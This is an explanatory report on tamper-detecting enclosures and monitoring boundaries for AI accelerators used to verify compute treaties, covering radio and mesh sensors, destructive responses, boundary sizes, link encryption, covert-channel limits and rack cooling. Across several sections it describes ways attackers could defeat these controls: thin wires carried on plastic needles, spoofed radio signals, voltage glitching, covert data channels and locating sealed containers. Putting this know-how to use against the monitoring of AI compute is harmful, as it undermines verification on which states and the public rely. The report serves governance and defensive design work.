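If the needle gets through the wall, the system may still detect it inside by using radio waves. Two antennas in a closed metal case exchange a signal, which reflects off the walls and components and reaches the receiver by many paths. A foreign object changes some of those paths. The system records a reference signal while the case is known to be intact and compares later signals with it.

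Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, measured the signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. If *a* is the reference strength at one frequency and *b* is the current strength, the difference between them is

1 − 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²).

This is zero when the strengths are equal, 0.2 when one is twice the other, and close to 1 when they are very different. The system averages the result over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

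In an empty aluminium box, the radio reliably detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was at least 16 mm inside. Detection is harder in a working computer, because fans move and components expand as they warm up. The researchers therefore repeated the test for ten days in a running Dell server, the same size as the one in the mesh example, while its processors alternated between idling and full load. A robot lowered a 1 mm needle 40 mm into the case through pre-drilled holes in the lid.

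The system first took 300 readings of the intact server and discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most. Using a laboratory instrument and a threshold that produced no false alarms, it then detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes, with the number varying over the ten days. Radio chips costing less than $5 detected the needle at 90 to 108 of the holes.

Those 117 holes were all in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The team left out of the long test about 50 other holes that the needle could have entered, because they led to a region where it had little effect on the signal. More antennas might cover that region. Sensitivity is also poor close to the metal walls. In the empty box, a 0.3 mm needle made no noticeable difference until it was about 10 mm inside. The server's main circuit board is mounted near the bottom of the case, so an attack from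 below would probably be harder to detect than the tested attack from above.

Every needle in these experiments was metal. Staat and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test it, that an attacker could instead use a plastic needle to support a wire less than 0.05 mm thick, leaving much less metal for the radio to detect.

The radio also reacts more slowly than a mesh. The laboratory instrument took 250 milliseconds per reading and the cheap chips took 700. Because the prototype averages ten readings, a completely new average would take 2.5 or 7 seconds. The team hadn't tried to optimise the speed and expects further engineering to improve it.

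A state could build a copy of the enclosure to learn how an intrusion changes the signal, then transmit a false signal into the receiver to hide a real attack. Staat and colleagues assumed that the radio environment was too complex for anyone to do this. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, drop that assumption and add a panel with 64 small reflectors. The system can switch each reflector between two states and change the pattern unpredictably. An attacker who doesn't know the current pattern can't work out which false signal to send.

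The researchers tested the panel in a desktop computer with a case measuring 43 × 43 × 20.5 cm, inserting a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm deep at 250 positions. With a signal 7 gigahertz wide, the radio detected every insertion. Such a wide signal may break the rules on radio use, so they also tried a band of only 20 megahertz. In that band, the radio missed 77 percent of insertions with the reflectors in a fixed pattern, and between 36 and 70 percent with random patterns, depending on the pattern. The researchers found that they could choose better patterns, without knowing anything about the attack, by minimising the strength of the received signal.

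Radio has come closer to rack size than the other methods. The server and the desktop case each enclose between 30 and 40 litres, but a full-height rack encloses more than 1,000. A rack would need many more antennas, and its dense metal trays would create more areas with poor coverage. One practical advantage of radio over a mesh foil is that technicians can open the case, close it again and record a new reference. But both sides of a treaty would have to trust that nobody had altered the contents before the new recording.

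### A mesh that moves

Götte and Scheuermann use a coarser and cheaper mesh, and spin it to make it hard to attack. In their inertial HSM, a cage of circuit boards rotates around a stationary computer. The boards can have gaps between them because the mesh only needs to sweep past each part of the computer once per turn. Air can flow through the gaps to cool the computer.

To cut or bypass the mesh, an attacker has to stop the cage or follow its motion. An accelerometer on the cage measures centrifugal acceleration, which is proportional to the radius and to the square of the rotation speed. Halving the speed therefore reduces the acceleration to a quarter, which any commercial accelerometer can detect.

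At 1,000 revolutions per minute and a radius of 10 cm, the acceleration is about 100 times that of gravity, far more than a person could survive. A robot trying to solder the cage would have to match its speed to within about 50 parts per million to stay over a 5 mm patch for ten seconds. Accidental shaking is unlikely to cause a false alarm, because even the strongest earthquakes rarely exceed a tenth of the acceleration of gravity.

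The prototype reached more than 1,000 revolutions per minute, although it vibrated so much that its builders had to clamp it to a workbench. Its accelerometer readings closely matched the theory. The sensor took ten readings a second, while the proposed design has the cage report its condition to the computer at least 100 times a second. A lamp shining on solar cells powered the electronics on the cage.

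The weakest place is where the shaft passes through the mesh. The mesh moves slowly there, and an attacker may be able to insert a tool. A second rotating disc inside the cage would leave less room for the tool, but it would add moving parts.

The prototype has room for one or two Raspberry Pis, which are credit-card-sized computers, but not for a server's main board. A version for a rack would need a cage more than a metre across. Power and data reach the stationary computer through the hollow shaft, which is 6 mm wide in the prototype. The power, network and cooling lines of an accelerator rack would need a much wider shaft, which would enlarge the part of the enclosure that is hardest to protect. Of the methods tested so far, this one seems the least suited to a rack.

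### Attacks that leave the wall intact

An attacker can sometimes make a chip accept unauthorised firmware without drilling, by briefly disturbing the power supply during a signature check. Voltage sensors monitor for such disturbances. HSMs also use temperature and radiation sensors, because extreme cold or radiation can preserve the contents of some memory chips despite an attempt to erase them. Light sensors can detect an opening in the wall, but only if light enters through it.

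Petrie and Aarne also suggest sensors that detect lasers and measure the rate of temperature change. They would spread sensors throughout the enclosure and let each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker couldn't prevent it by disabling a single component. These sensors react quickly and are easier to add to a rack than a continuous mesh, but they need power and each detects only one kind of disturbance.

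*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) notes that sensors may need to be calibrated differently for accelerators because accelerators run hot. IBM specifies an operating temperature of only 10 to 35 °C for the 4765 cryptographic card. A temperature that would indicate an attack on such a card could be normal for a chip that is training a model.

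An attacker outside the enclosure may also learn secrets by measuring electromagnetic emissions, without changing anything the sensors measure. Shielding helps, as does keeping sensitive chips away from the wall. Götte and Scheuermann note that a larger enclosure allows more distance, so in this respect a rack could be easier to protect than a card. No enclosure can detect an attacker who exploits a software flaw through the normal network connection.

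### Power for the sensors

An attacker's obvious first step is to unplug the machine. Active sensors therefore need a battery, whether they measure a mesh, a radio signal or the temperature. If the power fails completely, nobody can be sure what happened to the hardware during the interruption, so Staat and colleagues would treat even a temporary loss of power as a breach.

Battery-powered sensors make storage and delivery awkward, because the manufacturer has to activate them at the factory and keep them running until the device reaches its owner. According to Immler and colleagues, HSM makers typically use priority shipping and insulated boxes with gel packs, because heat or vibration on the way could set off the alarm. If the battery runs out, the device loses its keys. HP's Atalla module relies on ten batteries, two on the card that carries it and eight on an expansion card.

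Batteries also limit how well the sensors work. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, Obermaier and Immler (2018) accept that battery-backed monitoring can respond instantly, but argue that it has too little power for highly sensitive measurements. They therefore recommend more work on enclosures that use physical unclonable functions (PUFs). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also suggests exploring PUFs to avoid batteries in AI hardware.

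A spinning mesh uses more power than a stationary one. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that the motor would draw up to 10 watts, so a large laptop battery would last about ten hours. A 48-hour delivery would need the equivalent of five to ten such batteries. Once the machine was installed, the data centre's existing backup supply could power the motor, but the data centre's owner controls that supply and, under a treaty, may also be the attacker.

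The enclosure could respond automatically when the battery fails. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo by the flexHEG's designers, proposes a circuit that needs power to hold back the destructive response, so cutting the power would destroy the accelerator. This would prevent an attacker from disabling the response simply by cutting the power, but a dead battery could also destroy expensive equipment that nobody had touched.

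Some materials can record an intrusion without electricity. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) describes chip packages made with shape-memory materials, which change form permanently when someone tampers with them. An inspector could later check the package for this change. The idea is at an early stage, and it provides evidence of an attack but does not stop it.

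### What the response destroys

Once a sensor detects the needle, the alarm has to reach the protected computer. An attacker might try to smash the alarm circuit first, perhaps with a hammer or a gun. Götte and Scheuermann recommend making the circuit tough enough to finish its work, or the computer so brittle that the blow destroys it first. Immler and colleagues use a heartbeat, a signal that the monitor keeps sending to the computer while it detects no problem. If the heartbeat stops, even because an attacker has destroyed the monitor, the computer erases its secrets.

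In an NVL72 rack, a single alarm would have to reach 72 accelerators. If each accelerator shut down when it stopped receiving its own heartbeat signal, an attacker couldn't keep some of them running by cutting the alarm wires.

HSMs usually respond to an intrusion by erasing their keys, which they can do almost instantly because they hold the keys in memory that needs constant power. However, an accelerator that has lost its keys can still compute. Petrie and Aarne add that other parties have to find out about the breach, or the owner might put the compromised accelerator back into service. They propose that every accelerator send frequent messages confirming that it is intact, and that someone investigate when the messages stop.

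An enclosure with a PUF can also encrypt the firmware, or the finely tuned settings that the accelerator needs to operate, with a key derived from the PUF. If the wall is damaged, the device can't rebuild the key and won't start. This works only until a usable copy of the firmware leaks.

An enclosure can respond to an intrusion by permanently damaging the chip, which doesn't depend on keeping firmware secret. Capacitors near the chip could store energy during normal operation and release it when the enclosure detects an intrusion, exposing critical circuits to a voltage they can't withstand. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for existing accelerators because it needs only simple additions to the surrounding circuits.

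Antifuses would have to be part of the chip's design. An antifuse is a tiny connection that starts open and closes permanently under high voltage. The manufacturer could place thousands or millions of them throughout the chip and design its arithmetic circuits to work only while they remain open. As with Petrie's distributed off-switches, repairing one part would leave the rest of the chip disabled.

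The most drastic proposal is a reactive material on the chip's surface whose heat would destroy critical components. Petrie and Aarne describe this as more experimental. Petrie and colleagues prefer methods that don't create serious new safety hazards, which is a reason to try electrical damage first.

| Response | Does it protect secrets? | Does it stop later use? | Does the chip have to change? |
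|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the keys | Yes | No | No |
| Withhold the firmware | Yes, if the same key encrypts them | Only while no usable copy leaks | No new silicon, but the manufacturer would probably have to help |
| Apply excessive voltage | Not reliably | Yes, if the damage is extensive | No |
| Close antifuses | Not by itself | Yes | Yes, throughout the silicon |
| Destroy the chip with heat | Only if the heat reaches the memory that holds them | Yes | The packaging would |

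An enclosure meant to protect secrets and enforce future limits would probably need to both erase the secrets and permanently damage the chip, because a key could survive in one part of a chip after another part was destroyed. The damage would also have to be thorough, since a state might accept losing a tenth of an accelerator's performance to escape supervision. The mesh, radio and spinning-cage experiments tested detection but did not try to disable an accelerator.

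### What a level 4 certificate covers

The United States certifies cryptographic devices under FIPS 140-3, a standard with four security levels. At level 3 and above, a device is expected to detect physical attacks and erase its keys in response. Level 4 calls for a sensing envelope around the whole device and protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages.

A level 4 certificate doesn't guarantee a very fine mesh. HP obtained both level 3 and level 4 certificates for its Atalla module under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. Both versions of the module had a mesh with 1 mm tracks, and the only difference Immler and colleagues could identify was that the level 4 version also erased its secrets when the temperature left a set range.

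A certified boundary can surround a whole machine, not just a card. Amazon has a level 3 HSM whose protected boundary is the metal chassis of an entire appliance, according to documents that Staat and colleagues quote. The documents mention only a removable cover and a switch that causes the device to erase its keys. IBM's 4767, a level 4 expansion card, has a mesh as well as voltage and temperature sensors. The mesh offers much more protection against careful drilling than Amazon's switch does.

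In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a level 4 certificate, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Neither company publishes much about its devices' physical protections, so outsiders have little basis for judging how well the devices would withstand an attack by a state.

IBM's card fits into a single expansion slot in a server, while an enclosure around even one NVL72 tray would have to hold four accelerators along with their processors and network cards. It would also have to release far more heat. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that a processor in a conventional HSM can give off only about 30 watts, because the heat has to pass through several millimetres of resin. The tray's four accelerators give off up to 4,800 watts, 160 times as much. Petrie and colleagues add that accelerators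 may need more connections to other machines, or more delicate ones, and each connection has to pass through the enclosure's wall.

Petrie and colleagues suggest adapting the FIPS tests for AI hardware. The existing levels cover how a device protects keys and other secrets, so a device can pass by erasing them. For a treaty that has to restrain a state after it stops cooperating, testers would also have to attack working accelerators and check that none could still compute afterwards.

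## Should the boundary go around a chip, a server, a rack or a group of racks?

Most enclosures on sale today hold a single card. Proposals for AI hardware range from an enclosure around one accelerator to a perimeter around a whole data centre. Small boundaries let the parties to a treaty monitor each accelerator separately. Large boundaries are quicker to design and can surround accelerators that already exist. The boundary's size also determines where the guarantee processor goes, what data it can read, and which cables run outside the enclosure and need encryption.

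For a system like Nvidia's NVL72, the main options are:

| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Where the guarantee processor could go | Connections that cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 1 | On the same chip or next to it | All of them |
| One tray | 4 | In the network cards or the tray's management module | Fast links between accelerators, and the data-centre network |
| One rack | 72 | In the network cards or a gateway machine | The data-centre network |
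| Eight racks | 576 | On the cables that leave the group | The data-centre network |
| Whole data centre | 100,000 or more | Where the building's network meets the outside world | Outside connections only |

### One enclosure per accelerator

In the original flexHEG design, which Petrie and colleagues published in 2024, each accelerator shares an enclosure with its memory and a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor is a separate chip between the accelerator and everything else. All data and instructions pass through it, so it can read, block or encrypt them. Petrie and Aarne call a component in this position an interlock. The main advantage of an interlock is that nobody has to trust the accelerator's reports or know much about how the accelerator works.

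If a treaty limits the total number of calculations used to train a model, no accelerator can check the limit alone, because each does only a small part of the work. Each guarantee processor therefore attaches a signed receipt to every result it sends, recording the number of calculations used to produce that result. The next guarantee processor adds its own accelerator's work and passes on the new total. If combining several results would exceed the limit, it blocks the operation. The developer can later prove that a model stayed under the limit without revealing how it was trained. One unsolved problem is how to combine receipts efficiently without counting the same work twice.

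The rules can change after installation. A guarantee processor would accept new firmware only if an agreed number of parties had signed it. It might also stop the accelerator if no update arrived for, say, three months. Owners could always return to a basic version that limits only how many accelerators work together, so that updates could not be used to impose ever stricter rules.

Petrie and colleagues favoured one enclosure per accelerator because it is the simplest way to ensure that every accelerator follows the rules. It also lets the operator replace a failed accelerator without replacing others. IFP, an American think tank, likewise proposes adding the enclosure and guarantee processor directly to AI chips.

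The guarantee processor could be part of the accelerator chip itself. According to Petrie and Aarne, each Nvidia accelerator reportedly contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, some of which manage the whole chip and can reach its memory. With Nvidia's help, a firmware update might turn one into a guarantee processor. An attacker would then have to interfere with signals inside the chip. But the design is secret, so a rival state would find it hard to confirm that the firmware does only what Nvidia claims. A separate, open-source chip is easier to audit, but its connections to the accelerator are easier for an attacker to reach.

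### What it costs to encrypt the links

Accelerators that work on the same job constantly exchange data. If each has its own enclosure, the data travels over exposed cables, where an attacker could copy a model or insert false messages. The guarantee processors therefore need to encrypt the data and check that nobody has altered it.

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100. It can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with other accelerators over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection. The standard AES-256 cipher takes roughly 50 operations per byte, and checking for alterations adds about half as many again, for a total of 75. The H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second, so the share of its computing power needed is

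(900 × 10^9 × 75) / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 0.034,

or about 3 percent. Petrie and colleagues' earlier estimate assumed 60 operations per byte and no check for alterations, which gives 2.7 percent.

Encrypting the traffic between the accelerator and its memory would take about 11 percent, because that traffic can reach 3 trillion bytes a second. This is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure. Encrypting the traffic over PCIe, the slower connection to the rest of the server, would take only about 0.5 percent.

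A boundary around an NVL72 rack keeps the NVLink cables inside, unless optical NVLink connects the rack to others. Only the data-centre network crosses the boundary. A modern network card carries up to 100 billion bytes a second, so by the same method, encrypting its traffic would take about 0.4 percent of an H100's computing power. Many network cards already have encryption circuits. On these figures, a rack boundary saves around 3 percent of each accelerator's capacity.

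The saving is probably smaller on newer hardware. Doubling both the link speed and the computing speed would leave the share at 3 percent, but that estimate is for a chip without special encryption circuits. Harack and colleagues report that Nvidia advertises confidential computing across large groups of Blackwell accelerators at nearly the speed of unencrypted work. The later Vera Rubin rack also encrypts its internal links, including NVLink, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. If these features perform as advertised, avoiding the slowdown from encryption is no longer a strong reason to prefer a rack.

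Control of the encryption keys matters more for a treaty, because only accelerators with the right keys can work together. Petrie and Aarne describe a procedure that would let an outside body approve each group:

1. The operator declares which devices will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor asks the outside body for permission, and receives the public keys of the approved recipients.
3. It generates a random session key for its outgoing data, encrypts the session key separately for each recipient, and sends it to them.
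4. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the sender's data.

The outside body could refuse a group that exceeds the treaty's size limit. Alternatively, the guarantee processors could look up the public keys in a local table, without contacting anyone.

Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators. An attacker who broke into a single recipient could read that sender's messages and forge new ones. Some network switches also perform calculations on the data they carry, so they would need their own guarantee processors. Larger boundaries make the procedure much simpler because they reduce the number of endpoints. A cluster of 16,000 accelerators has 16,000 endpoints if each accelerator has its own enclosure, but only 223 if each enclosure surrounds a rack of 72.

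### A server-sized boundary

Petrie and colleagues also list a variant in which a single enclosure surrounds a server, and the server's switches or general-purpose processors enforce the rules for all the accelerators inside. The benefit depends on the server's layout. In an NVL72, the four accelerators in a tray communicate with the others through switches elsewhere in the rack, so an enclosure around the tray would leave all the NVLink cables exposed.

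A tray offers several places to add a guarantee processor to existing hardware. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card especially promising. Operators can replace it with one from another manufacturer, as Amazon is doing in its NVL72 systems. Everything sent to the wider network passes through it, and it can read the accelerator's memory directly. But in an NVL72, NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the network card, so guarantee processors there suit a boundary around the whole rack better than one around a tray.

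The module that manages the server's power and security is even easier to replace, but workload data doesn't pass through it, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. A device could also go in one of the tray's eight drive slots, if the operator has left one empty. Nvidia might have to change its confidential computing, which currently prevents such devices from reading the accelerator's memory.

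### Racks and pods

Harack and colleagues argue that the pod, which contains dozens to hundreds of accelerators, is a useful unit to enclose. One accelerator's share of a job may look like ordinary multiplication of large tables of numbers, but a pod's inputs and outputs describe a complete task, such as a training step or a reply to a user. That is closer to what a treaty would regulate.

Recording everything the accelerators in a pod send to each other would be impractical, so Harack and colleagues suggest using a gateway machine to record only what enters and leaves the pod. For each piece of data, the gateway gives the Verifier a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data but doesn't reveal its contents. The Prover keeps the data. Later, a data centre that both sides have checked can compare the data with the hashes and test whether the work complied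 with the treaty. Harack and colleagues would keep each pod at least a few feet from other equipment to make stray signals harder to pick up. They leave open how large a pod can be before this monitoring becomes inadequate.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, proposes a sheet-metal enclosure around eight NVL72 racks in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The enclosure has doors for maintenance. Monitoring devices record the traffic on the optical cables, and the enclosure is meant to stop the Prover from sending data by any other route. It has no tamper response, and the design assumes a guarded building and a covert adversary.

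Eight racks are enough for inference, the everyday use of a trained model. Operators often use one pod to process users' requests and another to generate the replies, which requires a fast connection between the two. But each pod usually contains several units of each type, so a single pod could do both jobs. Even if each accelerator produced thousands of words or word fragments per second, only a few billion bits per second would have to cross the boundary. Training across several pods requires much more data to cross, and MIRI estimates that each pod would need hundreds of fast optical converters at its boundary.

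Hidden signals are the main difficulty. Researchers have made ordinary memory chips transmit 100,000 bits a second by radio through 15 cm of concrete. Sound in steel or cooling water, and electrical signals in power cables, could carry much more. A standard formula gives the highest possible rate:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where *C* is the number of bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band, and *S/N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Metal walls weaken the signal, and jammers add noise. Sensors, which can subtract the jammer's known noise, force the attacker to transmit more quietly. To limit a band of one billion hertz to 1,000 bits a second, the defenders would have to keep the signal below a millionth of the strength of the noise.

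MIRI would tolerate leaks of a few thousand bits a second, because stopping every leak would cost much more. At 5,000 bits a second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each would take more than three years. The limit would therefore protect against the theft of a large model, but the same connection could carry about 600 characters of text a second, so someone could still use an undeclared model already inside and receive its answers. MIRI suggests wiping the hardware's memory periodically to help remove such a model. The design came from a three-week review of existing research, and MIRI expects governments would want to build and attack a prototype before relying on it.

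### A data centre in a shipping container

A state may accept checks on what its military AI hardware does but not want its rivals to know where that hardware is. For such hardware, Harack and colleagues suggest sealing one or more pods in a standard shipping container. The container's wall, or a layer inside it, would be the security boundary.

Inspectors from both sides would examine the equipment in a shared facility, then close the container and turn on its tamper sensors and monitoring. The owner could take it anywhere, and would route its messages through their own network to hide its location. If the container stopped reporting for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring it back for inspection.

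The monitoring data could still reveal where the container is. A rival might set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse, note exactly when the container's sensors registered it, and calculate how far away the container is. Repeating this from several places would reveal the location. Shielding, less precise sensors and processing the data only under confidential computing would make this harder.

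States may also refuse detailed checks of their military computations. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest a more limited agreement that allows containers to run trained models but keeps major development in larger data centres at known locations. If a state left the agreement, its rivals could target those data centres but would probably not find all its containers. This might make a surprise attack less tempting. Harack and colleagues describe the container as highly speculative.

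### A boundary around the whole cluster

In the largest proposals, the enclosure is the data centre itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that records hashes of all traffic between a cluster of 100,000 or more accelerators and the outside world. The Prover could hide information in the timing of messages or in header fields that the sender can choose freely, such as session numbers, so the gateway also evens out the timing and overwrites those fields. A Verifier can later choose a hash and demand that the Prover reveal the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

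The gateway is designed to stop the Prover from secretly sending out the results of a forbidden job, but it can't stop anyone from running one inside the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to others to guard the building against hidden transmitters. They suggest adding monitors to the connections inside the cluster as a further safeguard, which would create smaller boundaries within the large one.

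In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, flexHEG co-author Onni Aarne proposes extending attestation and confidential computing from individual machines to the entire data centre. Tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check would protect the building.

### Why larger boundaries could be ready sooner

An enclosure around a single accelerator has to fit that accelerator model closely. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be faster to design because they need less adaptation to the hardware inside. The NVL72's rack dimensions follow an open standard, so an outside company could build an enclosure to the published measurements. New chip features, by contrast, would take years to spread.

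A larger boundary can also include accelerators that have no useful security features. Harack and colleagues point out that the parties don't need to trust the accelerators themselves if they can monitor everything that enters and leaves the enclosure. This would help cover older accelerators, and those made in countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest ones.

Another advantage is that rival states could examine the monitoring equipment. Harack and colleagues know of no way to inspect a leading accelerator without destroying it, but laboratories can reliably image simple chips with a single layer and larger features. These chips are slower, but speed matters less at a rack's boundary than beside an accelerator, because less data crosses the boundary. Even so, by the figures above, 72 network cards could carry more than 7,000 billion bytes a second. Simple monitoring chips would therefore suit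 inference, which has modest traffic, better than large training runs. Their simplicity also makes them easier to attack, so they would need good physical protection.

The two sides may not have to trust the same chip. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side could install its own device to hash the same traffic, then compare the results. A device from a third country would be a further check. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, an optical splitter sends the Prover a copy of every message that the gateway sends to the Verifier, so the Prover can confirm that the Verifier receives only hashes. The splitter has no processor in which anyone could hide a back door.

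MIRI's working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also describes a system that the parties could add to existing hardware and, in principle, build from off-the-shelf parts. It doesn't require a chip that both sides trust, but it needs guards and inspectors to make sure that the devices are installed and wired correctly. A state that won't allow foreign inspectors into its data centres would benefit little from this approach.

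### Accelerators that never reach the enclosure

An enclosure fitted at the data centre doesn't protect accelerators during packaging, assembly and shipping, and someone could divert them at any of these stages. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their design, in which the manufacturer adds the guarantee processor as a separate part after making the accelerator.

The strongest argument for a boundary around the chip is that it can be in place much earlier. Putting the guarantee processor on the same piece of silicon as the accelerator puts the boundary in place even earlier, because the factory makes the two together and no accelerator exists without a guarantee processor.

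Larger boundaries depend on good chip tracking instead. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) propose following every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. They think this is feasible today because TSMC dominates the advanced packaging, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, that leading accelerators need. But they warn that stealing chips in transit becomes a more useful way to cheat as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

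Tracking new chips doesn't account for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, and another 1.1 million were in China. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

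Those chips don't have guarantee processors, and changing future designs won't add them. Any treaty would therefore have to find and register existing accelerators, whichever boundary it used. Building protection into the chip helps prevent the diversion of new accelerators, but its advantage over a rack enclosure would grow only as existing ones wore out or became too slow to matter.

As a remedy, Petrie and colleagues suggest cryptographic pairing, which would stop an accelerator from working without its own guarantee processor. The accelerator could, for example, send a random number each time it starts and wait for the guarantee processor to sign it. The factory would store the matching public key in the accelerator, so the accelerator would reject a signature from any other device. A thief who intercepted only the accelerator couldn't use it.

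The check has to be inside the accelerator, so pairing makes it somewhat slower to add an enclosure later. New chips could have the check built into their circuits. Existing ones would need new firmware from the manufacturer, and an attacker might be able to bypass the check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment. Pairing is also simplest when each accelerator has its own guarantee processor. If one gateway served a whole rack, it would need to pair with all 72 accelerators, and somebody would have to authorise a new pairing after every replacement.

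### Work that stays inside the boundary

A large enclosure can conceal a large computation. MIRI notes that smaller perimeters leave smaller groups of accelerators free to communicate without monitoring. Eight NVL72 racks contain 576 accelerators, more than a quarter of the 2,048 that DeepSeek used to train V3. If they were only as fast as DeepSeek's, they could do the same work in about three and a half times as long. They are from a newer generation, so they would take less time than that.

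The Prover would still have to bring training data in and take the finished model out, and both would normally pass through the gateway. The Prover could disguise this traffic as permitted work, but could be caught if the Verifier later asked to repeat that work and compare the results. Monitoring inputs and outputs is therefore more useful when the Verifier can rerun a sample of the declared jobs. Harack and colleagues warn that a perimeter alone can't rule out every form of cheating, because a Verifier who can read all the traffic may still not understand it.

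If each accelerator has its own boundary, the guarantee processor can follow a computation from one accelerator to the next and stop it before it breaks a limit. A gateway around a group of accelerators can block data from entering or leaving, but it cannot directly count the calculations inside. Treaties that limit the size of training runs therefore need a smaller boundary, or additional monitors inside a large one. If a treaty mainly restricts which models the public can use, monitoring the group's inputs and outputs may be enough.

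### Boundaries inside other boundaries

The parties can use more than one boundary. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the chip its own enclosure and putting a larger one around it. Reaching the chip's circuits already takes advanced equipment, such as a focused ion beam, and the outer enclosure would make it harder to get such tools into place.

Network monitoring can have layers too. Harack and colleagues describe gateways for both the pods and the data centre. A message from a pod to the outside world would leave a record at each gateway. To hide the message, an attacker would have to compromise at least two roots of trust, one in each gateway.

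The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) applies the same principle to protecting valuable AI models from theft. It calls for shielded enclosures around the racks that handle them, and requires model data to stay encrypted until it is inside the accelerator, so that an intruder who got through the enclosure couldn't read the data from the cables. Encrypting the links inside the rack gives up the saving a rack boundary was supposed to offer, but accelerators such as Vera Rubin already have the circuits for it.

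Nested boundaries would also allow a treaty to start with existing hardware. The parties could first put enclosures around racks or pods, then introduce accelerators with paired guarantee processors as operators replaced old equipment. The outer enclosure would protect both old and new accelerators, and the inner boundary would make the new ones less useful to anyone who diverted them. But the layers would provide much less security if they shared a weakness. For instance, if the same company wrote the firmware for the chip and the gateway, a single flaw or stolen signing key might compromise both.

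## Can a sealed rack be cooled, powered and connected, and at what price?

An enclosure around a rack of accelerators has to keep tools out while letting electricity and data through. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which has to be removed as fast as it is produced. HSM makers mostly avoid this problem by keeping their devices small and cool. Commercial HSMs rely entirely on conduction, according to Götte and Scheuermann, because an air duct or heat pipe would need a complex and costly bend where it crosses the security boundary. They estimate that a processor with an ordinary heatsink and fan could give off about 600 watts, compared with 30 watts behind resin. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed cooling and fast connections between chips as unsolved problems for tamper-proof AI hardware, and accelerators have since come to give off much more heat.

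### How much heat a rack gives off

The 72 accelerators in a Blackwell NVL72 rack give off up to 1,200 watts each, or up to about 86 kilowatts in total. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025) puts the whole rack at up to about 120 kilowatts. The rest comes from general-purpose processors, switches and other equipment.

The next model, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is now in full production, according to Nvidia. It has the same number of accelerators but needs nearly twice as much cooling. Supermicro, a server maker, sizes its cooling equipment for 227 kilowatts per rack in *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. A blog post by the vendor Cyfuture AI, *Why NVIDIA Vera Rubin Needs Liquid-Cooled AI Data Centers*, gives a range of 190 to 230 kilowatts per rack and puts each Rubin accelerator at 2.3 kilowatts.

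Nvidia has announced even hotter racks. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that a rack called Kyber would consume 600 kilowatts and arrive in the second half of 2027, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. The version Nvidia showed in 2026 appeared to hold only half as many accelerators, and Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, could not tell whether its power had fallen to 300 kilowatts. Nvidia is nevertheless preparing its power systems for one-megawatt racks.

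The amount of heat that water carries away depends on how much of it flows and how far it warms up:

*P* = *mc*Δ*T*,

where *P* is the heat in watts, *m* is the mass of water per second, *c* is the heat capacity of water (about 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree) and Δ*T* is the rise in temperature. If the water warms by 10 °C, a 120-kilowatt rack needs

*m* = 120,000 / (4,186 × 10) ≈ 2.9 kilograms a second,

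or about 170 litres a minute. A 10 °C rise is realistic. According to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (2026), coolant enters a Rubin system at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C. The coolant is a quarter propylene glycol, which holds less heat than water, so the real flow would be a few percent higher.

The table gives the water flow for each rack and the pipe width needed to carry it at two metres a second.

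| Rack | Heat | Water flow | Inner width of each pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell NVL72 | 120 kW | 170 litres a minute | 4 cm |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 kW | 325 litres a minute | 6 cm |
| Kyber, as announced in 2025 | 600 kW | 860 litres a minute | 10 cm |
| A future 1-megawatt rack | 1,000 kW | 1,430 litres a minute | 12 cm |

These are ordinary plumbing sizes, but an enclosure has to suit a particular generation of hardware. The Vera Rubin NVL72 uses the third version of the basic rack design its predecessors used, so an enclosure built for a Blackwell rack might fit around it but have pipes for only half the flow it needs.

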